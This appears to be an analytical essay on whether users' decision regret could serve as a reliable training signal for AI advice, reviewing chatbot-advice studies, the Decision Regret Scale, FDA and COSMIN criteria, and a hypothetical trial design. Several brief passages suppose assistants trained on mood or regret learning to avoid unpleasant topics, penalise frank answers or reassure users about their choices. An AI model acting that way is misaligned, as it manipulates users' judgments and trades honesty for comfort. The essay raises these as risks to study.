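In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recruited 2,302 people in Britain for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o and questioned them again two to three weeks later. They randomly assigned each person to a type of conversation. Most people discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, in one of eight versions of the conversation that differed in the model's instructions and in whether it had the person's details. A control group talked to it about hobbies and interests.

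At the follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group. The researchers also asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" On a five-point scale, people who had followed advice answered about 1 point higher than people who had not, both for personal advice (1.00) and for hobby advice (0.98). Overall answers from the personal and hobby groups were indistinguishable.

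The team also combined a set of established questionnaires on mood, anxiety and satisfaction into a single well-being score:

| Change in well-being, personal advice compared with hobbies | Estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) |
| Two to three weeks later | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |

Here the advice looked worse when measured immediately than when measured later, the opposite of what happened in the shop. Talking about a failing relationship is less pleasant than talking about gardening, however good the advice is. A developer who trained a chatbot on users' mood at the end of a conversation might teach it to steer them away from unpleasant subjects.

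People followed GPT-4o's advice slightly more often when it had their personal details (77.7% against 73.6%). Their later well-being was also slightly higher than that of people who received unpersonalized advice (0.05, 0.01 to 0.08), but they did no better than the hobby group.

These measures don't capture regret, since a person can feel worse after a decision she would make again, such as leaving a bad job. The study also compared advice with small talk, not with different advice. Its null result could mean that the advice was useless, or that one conversation rarely changes a person's life within three weeks. As Luettgau and colleagues point out, people who followed the advice may also have already been more ready to change, or may have reported what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

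Well-being is a noisy measure of whether a single piece of advice was good. In every condition, about 6% to 8% of people got noticeably worse on short screening questionnaires for depression or anxiety, and the rates were similar whatever they had discussed. If one of them had talked about changing careers, her decline would be weak evidence that the career advice was bad.

About 95% of the participants came back for the second session, a high rate, but they had joined a research panel and waited only a few weeks. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI's companion chatbots, and only 439 (37.1%) answered a second survey about a year later. About a quarter of those 439 had stopped using chatbots altogether. A company that surveyed only its current customers would miss people like them, who may include many of those with reason to regret its advice.

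### Did anyone use a regret scale?

One outcome in the newest of these studies is called decision regret. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships once a day for five days. One version of the chatbot had information from a survey each person had completed, another had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a control version had neither.

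After the last session, the researchers asked participants about regret over sharing information and over decisions made during the study. People who had used the survey version reported slightly more regret than the control group, but the difference could be due to chance (0.14 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.32). One caption in the paper suggests that this version may increase regret, which is more than the test supports. The difference was smaller for the version with summaries (0.08 points).

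Akbulut and colleagues were mainly interested in whether people regretted confiding in the chatbot, rather than whether its advice had turned out well. For example, a woman who confronted her sister on the fourth day because the chatbot suggested it would hardly know by the fifth whether that had been wise. The researchers name no regret questionnaire in the main text and do not cite the paper by Brehaut and colleagues on the DRS. People rated all three chatbots as more useful and more competent with each session.

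*Guidance Source Matters* (2025), an experiment on data analysis, asked people right after the task how much they regretted relying on the guidance they received, from 1 (none at all) to 7 (a lot). The median was 5 for guidance from an AI, 2 for guidance from an expert or a group of analysts, and 3.5 when people did not know the source. People may therefore judge advice partly by who they think gave it, so regret scores for a chatbot and a human adviser could differ even when their advice was equally good.

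*Would I regret being different?* (2025), a study of social norms about using AI, used the five items of the Decision Regret Scale (DRS). Participants read a short story about an employee and reported the regret they felt in that role. None had made the decision or lived with its results, so their answers describe imagined regret.

| Study | Who judged | When | On what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
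| Liang and colleagues, training | A language model | After a simulated outcome | Which of two conversations was better | Immediate judgments by the same model |
| Liang and colleagues, human study | 200 online participants | Same session, after learning the outcome | Satisfaction, and keeping or returning the item | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users | Usually soon after the answer | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Other versions of the model |
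| Sharma and colleagues | Claude users, with a model reading their words | Whenever they returned to the conversation | No question asked | Average rating of all conversations |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 people in Britain | Two to three weeks | Whether the advice made them feel better, and well-being | Conversation about hobbies |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 online participants | End of the fifth daily session | Regret about sharing information and decisions | Chatbot without personal information |
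| *Guidance Source Matters* | People doing a data task | Right after the task | Regret about relying on guidance | Guidance from other sources |
| *Would I regret being different?* | People imagining a role | After reading a story | The five DRS items | Other versions of the story |

Only the last of these studies is known to have used a validated regret scale, and its participants had no real decision to regret. Comparing the AI figures with clinical ones would therefore be a mistake. For example, the 64% regret rate in the simulated shop is the share of people who returned an imaginary purchase minutes after making it, while the 13% in CEASAR is the share of men who were still unhappy with their cancer treatment five years later.

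## What would a regret measure need before it could train an AI system?

Clinical researchers mostly use regret scores to compare groups of patients or to find risk factors, and an error in one patient's score hardly matters for either purpose. A training label, however, rates a single interaction, so a questionnaire that is good enough for a clinical trial may be too imprecise to label an AI system's answers.

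Haun and colleagues put the standard error of one bereaved carer's DRS score at 10.74 points. Random errors partly cancel in an average, so for a group of n carers the error shrinks to

10.74 ÷ √n

or about 1.1 points for 100 carers. Now suppose two people ask a chatbot about changing careers, get different answers, and one ends up with 10 points more regret than the other. If their scores have the same error as the carers' scores, the error in the difference is √2 × 10.74, or about 15 points. A developer who labelled the answers by comparing the two scores would prefer the wrong one about a quarter of the time. Other pairs would give no label at all. In the family practices of Becerra-Perez and colleagues, 43% of patients scored 0, so about 18% of randomly chosen pairs would tie at the bottom of the scale.

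The scale would have to be far more reliable for use with individuals. Its test-retest reliability (ICC) was 0.71 among carers. With the same spread of scores, the ICC would have to be about 0.93 for a researcher to tell a 15-point change in one carer's score from noise, and about 0.97 for a 10-point change.

COSMIN, an initiative that helps researchers choose health questionnaires, has a standard for this kind of error. The smallest detectable change should be smaller than the minimal important change, which is the smallest change that matters to patients (Mokkink, Elsman and Terwee, 2024, *COSMIN guideline for systematic reviews of patient-reported outcome measures version 2.0*). For an individual carer, the smallest detectable change on the DRS was just under 30 points. The DRS has no agreed minimal important change, but it could meet the standard for individuals only if changes of less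 than 30 points were unimportant. That seems unlikely, because many researchers classify any score above 25 as moderate to strong regret.

Developers could reply that training also averages. A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, and random errors partly cancel there too. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, the number of labels a developer needs grows roughly in proportion to

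1 ÷ (1 − 2e)²

so with a quarter of them wrong, the developer needs about four times as many. That is expensive but possible. Errors that follow a pattern do more damage, because collecting more data does not remove them. People who ask about losing their job will often have a bad year whatever advice they get. A reward model trained on their regret might learn to mark down the frank answers that such people tend to receive.

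### What regulators and methodologists ask of a questionnaire

Drug companies have a similar problem when they want to show that a treatment makes patients feel better. *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how they can justify their questionnaire. A company first names the concept of interest, which is what the scores are meant to measure. It then describes the context of use, which covers who will answer, how and when, and what the company will do with the scores. The FDA considers a measure fit for purpose when the evidence is strong enough to support that use.

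By this standard, the 2003 validation of the DRS supports using the scale to compare average regret in two groups of cancer patients. It gives much less support for using the scale to reward a chatbot's answers, because the people, the decisions and the use of the scores are different.

The FDA divides the company's argument into eight parts. The company explains why patients are the right people to ask. It shows that the questions cover every important part of the concept, staff administer them properly, people understand them as intended, and the scoring rule makes sense. It also shows that the scores do not depend too heavily on other influences, such as faulty memory, or on measurement error, and that they correspond to something that matters in patients' lives. The agency expects more evidence for the parts that are more doubtful. For most questionnaires, it recommends measuring test-retest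 reliability with an ICC, and it warns that internal consistency alone may not be enough.

FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2023), a companion document that was still a draft in October 2025, adds that a statistically significant effect may not be clinically meaningful. It asks companies to specify when they will measure and how they will combine the scores. Even a good questionnaire can give a poor result if a company summarises the scores badly, for example by averaging a symptom over a week when patients care most about its worst moments. Average regret could similarly mislead a developer if most of the harm falls on a few users who deeply regret an answer.

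Mokkink and colleagues give numerical criteria for several of these properties. They rank content validity first. A questionnaire has content validity if its questions are relevant, complete and properly understood. If high-quality evidence shows that a questionnaire lacks it, reviewers need not check anything else. Failure is common. They cite a review of quality-of-life questionnaires for people with diabetes in which only 27% of the disease-specific ones had sufficient content validity.

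The table compares the DRS with the main criteria. A full COSMIN review would also grade the quality of each study, so the last column is a rough judgment.

| COSMIN criterion | Evidence on the DRS | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions cover the whole concept | No question about how the person decided; Joseph-Williams and colleagues found regret questionnaires incomplete | Doubtful |
| One underlying factor (CFI above 0.95, or RMSEA below 0.06) | Good fit in Spain, but in China and Germany only after linking statements 2 and 4 | Mixed |
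| Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.70 | 0.74 to 0.93 in six studies, 0.40 in one | Mostly met |
| Test-retest ICC of at least 0.70 | 0.71 in two small subsamples | Barely met |
| Groups of people use the form alike | No difference found between men and women, but no comparison of languages or illnesses | Partly met |
| Smallest detectable change below minimal important change | Just under 30 points for one carer, with no agreed important change | Cannot be judged |
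| At least 75% of results match hypotheses set in advance | Brehaut and colleagues found the expected correlations with satisfaction and conflict | Probably met |
| Scores change when they should | Xu and colleagues and Haun and colleagues repeated the scale to check stability, not change | Open |

The criterion for a single factor is lenient because a model passes if any one fit index is good enough. In Reder and Kolip's mammography trial, the first model would pass with a CFI of 0.952 despite a poor RMSEA.

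The DRS does reasonably well on the criteria that matter for comparing groups, but its gaps would matter more in training. Without evidence that scores change when they should, for instance, a developer cannot assume that a user's score would rise after she learned that an answer was wrong. Researchers could test this by predicting whose scores will rise, then asking people to fill in the scale before and after they learn how a choice turned out.

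The FDA also asks companies to justify combining answers into one score. The DRS averages five answers as if one feeling caused them all, in which case they should rise and fall together. The guidance calls this a reflective model. In a composite model, the questions jointly define the concept and their answers need not rise and fall together, as when washing, dressing and eating make up "basic activities of daily living".

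A person can regret the option they chose, the outcome or the decision process without regretting the other two, so regret may be closer to a composite of the three than to a single quantity. A developer who combined the three into one reward would have to decide how much each should count. Giving outcome regret a large weight, for example, would reward an assistant for its users' good luck.

### The scale outside medicine

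*The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts* tried the DRS on 2,534 Italian university students. Each student read about an everyday choice, such as whether to watch a film or clean the house; go for a walk or pay a tax bill; or play video games or keep a promise. The students said what they would probably do and estimated how much they would regret it.

The scale worked well by the usual statistics. Alpha was 0.81, and a single factor fitted the answers closely (RMSEA 0.024) once the researchers linked statements 2 and 4, as the Chinese and German teams had done. Men and women used the form in the same way. The researchers did not repeat the questionnaire, so the study provides no evidence of test-retest reliability.

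The average score was 73, far above the averages in clinical studies. According to the published table, 83% of the students disagreed that they had made the right decision and none strongly agreed, which is implausible for a choice between a film and housework. The paper describes the direction of the answers inconsistently, so the researchers may have scored them backwards. If they did, the true average was about 27.

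The correlations also suggest that the regret scores were reversed. In the paper, students who made decisions rationally had more regret (a correlation of 0.33) and those who avoided decisions had less (−0.31). Regret was also higher among students with a strong drive to get moving towards their goals (0.34), which the researchers acknowledge contradicts earlier findings. Reversing the scores would remove the contradiction and would also mean that men had more regret than women instead of less. This is an inference that only the raw data could confirm or rule out.

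A scoring mistake like this would train the system to produce regret. Good psychometric results would not reveal the mistake, because alpha and the fit of the statistical model depend only on how closely the answers agree with each other. They are the same whichever end of the scale means regret.

The Italian study shows at most that the five statements still form a single scale when the decision is not medical. The students had not lived with any of the choices, and the researchers recommend testing the scale on real decisions about careers, relationships and purchases.

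### Judging a decision made for someone else

Developers often pay people to rate answers to other people's questions, or have a model rate them. In medicine, the nearest equivalent is asking relatives whether they regret a decision about a patient's care. *Reviewing next of kin regrets in surgical decision-making* covered 23 studies with 5,522 relatives. In 18 of the studies the patients were children, and none used a measure validated for relatives.

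Results varied widely even for the same operation. Five of the studies gave the DRS to parents whose sons had surgery for hypospadias, a condition in which the opening of the penis is not at the tip. Depending on the study, 45% to 92% of parents had some regret, and 6% to 40% scored above 25. (The review's text gives 59% as the highest rate of any regret, but its table includes the study with 92%.) The surgeons, countries and follow-up times also differed, so the questionnaire may not have caused the variation. Still, a developer could not use one group's rate as a benchmark for another.

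Evidence on whether relatives feel the same regret as patients is limited. The review describes two studies that found similar regret in patients and relatives, but one included only 13 relatives, and the review's table lists only combined results for the other. In a third study, of children born with large moles, parents expressed less regret if the mole had been removed than if it had not, but the children showed no such difference. Removal would therefore have looked like the better choice if the parents had supplied the training labels, but not if the children had.

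*(Re)Conceptualising ‘good’ proxy decision-making for research* cites an estimate that relatives, too, may be wrong about what a patient would want around a third of the time. The paper questions whether "accuracy" is the right test, because most of these studies ask about imaginary situations, so the relative has to match the patient's own guess about what she would decide. The test also assumes that she has one fixed preference to discover. A hired rater would probably predict a user's wishes less accurately than a relative predicts a patient's, because the rater may know nothing about the user except what is in the conversation, but these studies did not test raters.

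The FDA discourages proxy reports, in which someone answers as if they were the patient. When patients cannot answer for themselves, it recommends that an observer report only what they can see, such as a child's behaviour. The same rule would suit AI feedback. A rater can check whether an answer gave a false price or left out an option, but should not have to guess whether the user will regret following it. Liang and colleagues used a proxy in their simulated shop, where a model judged on the customer's behalf. Sharma and colleagues used a model that was closer to an observer, since it looked for users' own expressions of regret.

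### How AI advice differs from a treatment decision

A man who has had prostate surgery can name that decision and say roughly when he made it. Someone who asks a chatbot three questions a day asks more than a thousand a year, and few of them lead to anything she would remember as a decision. If she leaves her job and later regrets it, several conversations may have contributed to the decision, along with her partner, her manager and her savings. She could say how much she regrets leaving without knowing which answer was at fault.

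Timing is also harder with AI advice. The FDA wants questionnaires to cover a period short enough for people to remember accurately, but people can't judge a decision's consequences until they appear. Researchers can meet both requirements after an operation because patients remember having it. A user who asked an AI system for minor advice may forget the conversation before the advice has any effect.

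One advantage chatbots have over clinics is that the developer may have a transcript, so researchers can check what the assistant said instead of relying on the user's memory. In Selby and colleagues' fictional case, a transcript would have settled what the surgeon told Ms S about survival.

People also ask AI assistants for advice often enough that researchers could compare the same person's regret under two versions of an assistant. One version could advise her on a random selection of her minor purchases, and the other could advise her on the rest. Her general tendency to regret things would affect the results for both versions equally. This would not work for major decisions, which are rare and affect each other.

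A larger problem is that training changes the adviser in response to the scores. The FDA warns of expectation bias, in which people's answers reflect how well they think they should be doing, for instance because they know they are getting the new drug. The usual remedy is to hide which treatment each person receives. Researchers can easily hide which version of a chatbot someone is using, but the chatbot can still influence her later judgment. She may go back and ask it whether she chose well, and an assistant trained to reduce regret might have learned to reassure her.

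Liang and colleagues avoided part of this problem because their method (RLHS) took the facts about the outcome from a simulation that the chatbot could not influence. A real user's judgment lacks this protection because the conversation may have changed the standards she judges by. None of the AI studies by Liang, Sharma, Luettgau, Akbulut and their colleagues measured how strong this effect is. A sensible precaution would be to collect users' judgments outside the assistant and check them against facts, such as what the user knew when she decided.

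### A trial that could test the measure

In a hypothetical trial, researchers recruit school leavers who hold offers from at least two universities and must accept one by a fixed date. A computer randomly assigns each applicant to one of two versions of an assistant. Version A recommends an offer as soon as the applicant asks. Version B first asks what matters to the applicant, then sets out the advantages and drawbacks of every offer. Applicants do not know how the versions differ, and the staff who contact them later do not know which version each applicant used.

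| When | What the researchers record |
|---|---|
| Before the conversation | Decisional conflict, how much each feature of a course matters to the applicant, and written expectations about workload, rent and friends |
| After it, just before the deadline | Conflict and expectations again, and a short test of facts about all the offers |
| Three months after the course starts | Regret about the option, the process and the outcome, each asked separately |
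| Twelve months after the course starts | The same three kinds of regret, and whether the student has changed course or left |

Written expectations avoid CEASAR's reliance on memory. Recording them again after the conversation would show whether one version had simply made people more pessimistic. Both follow-up dates are set from the start of the course, so everyone will have had the same time to experience it. A student who leaves is asked about the original choice of university.

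The researchers would also calculate values-choice congruence, using the priorities each applicant gave before talking to the assistant. A small subsample would answer the regret questions again two weeks after each date, to show how much scores vary by chance.

Suppose version B led to less regret. If its users also knew more and made choices that better fitted their priorities, the assistant probably helped them decide. If their knowledge and choices were no better but their expectations had fallen, the assistant probably reduced regret only by lowering those expectations. Regret might also stay the same while users learned more and made choices that better fitted their priorities, as in the Cochrane review of decision aids. Developers who trained on regret would then be unable to tell that the advice had improved.

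To work out how many people the trial needs, the researchers have to assume a difference worth finding. Suppose 16% of applicants would regret their option after using version A and 11% after using version B, which are the rates for surgery and radiotherapy in CEASAR. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 × 0.84 + 0.11 × 0.89) ÷ (0.16 − 0.11)² ≈ 730

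or about 1,460 people in all. If a fifth of them stop answering before the final questionnaire, the researchers would have to recruit about 915 per group.

This calculation covers one comparison, but measuring three kinds of regret at two dates gives six. If the six were independent and the versions were equivalent, the chance of at least one statistically significant difference would be about 26%. The researchers should therefore name their main outcome in advance, such as option regret at twelve months.

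A difference of five percentage points may also be optimistic. Many applicants will have made up their minds before they use the assistant. If only half are open to advice, the difference might shrink to 2.5 points (16% against 13.5%), and the trial would need about 3,150 people per group.

Even a clear result would apply to the two versions as a whole, not to individual answers. Suppose the true regret rates are 16% for version A and 11% for version B, and a developer makes each training label by picking one user of each version and preferring the version whose user has no regret. About 77% of pairs would produce no label, nearly always because neither user regrets the choice. Among the remaining pairs, about 39% of the labels would wrongly favour version A. Developers could use regret to choose between versions with a trial of this size, but a label from a single pair of users would be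 only a little more reliable than chance.
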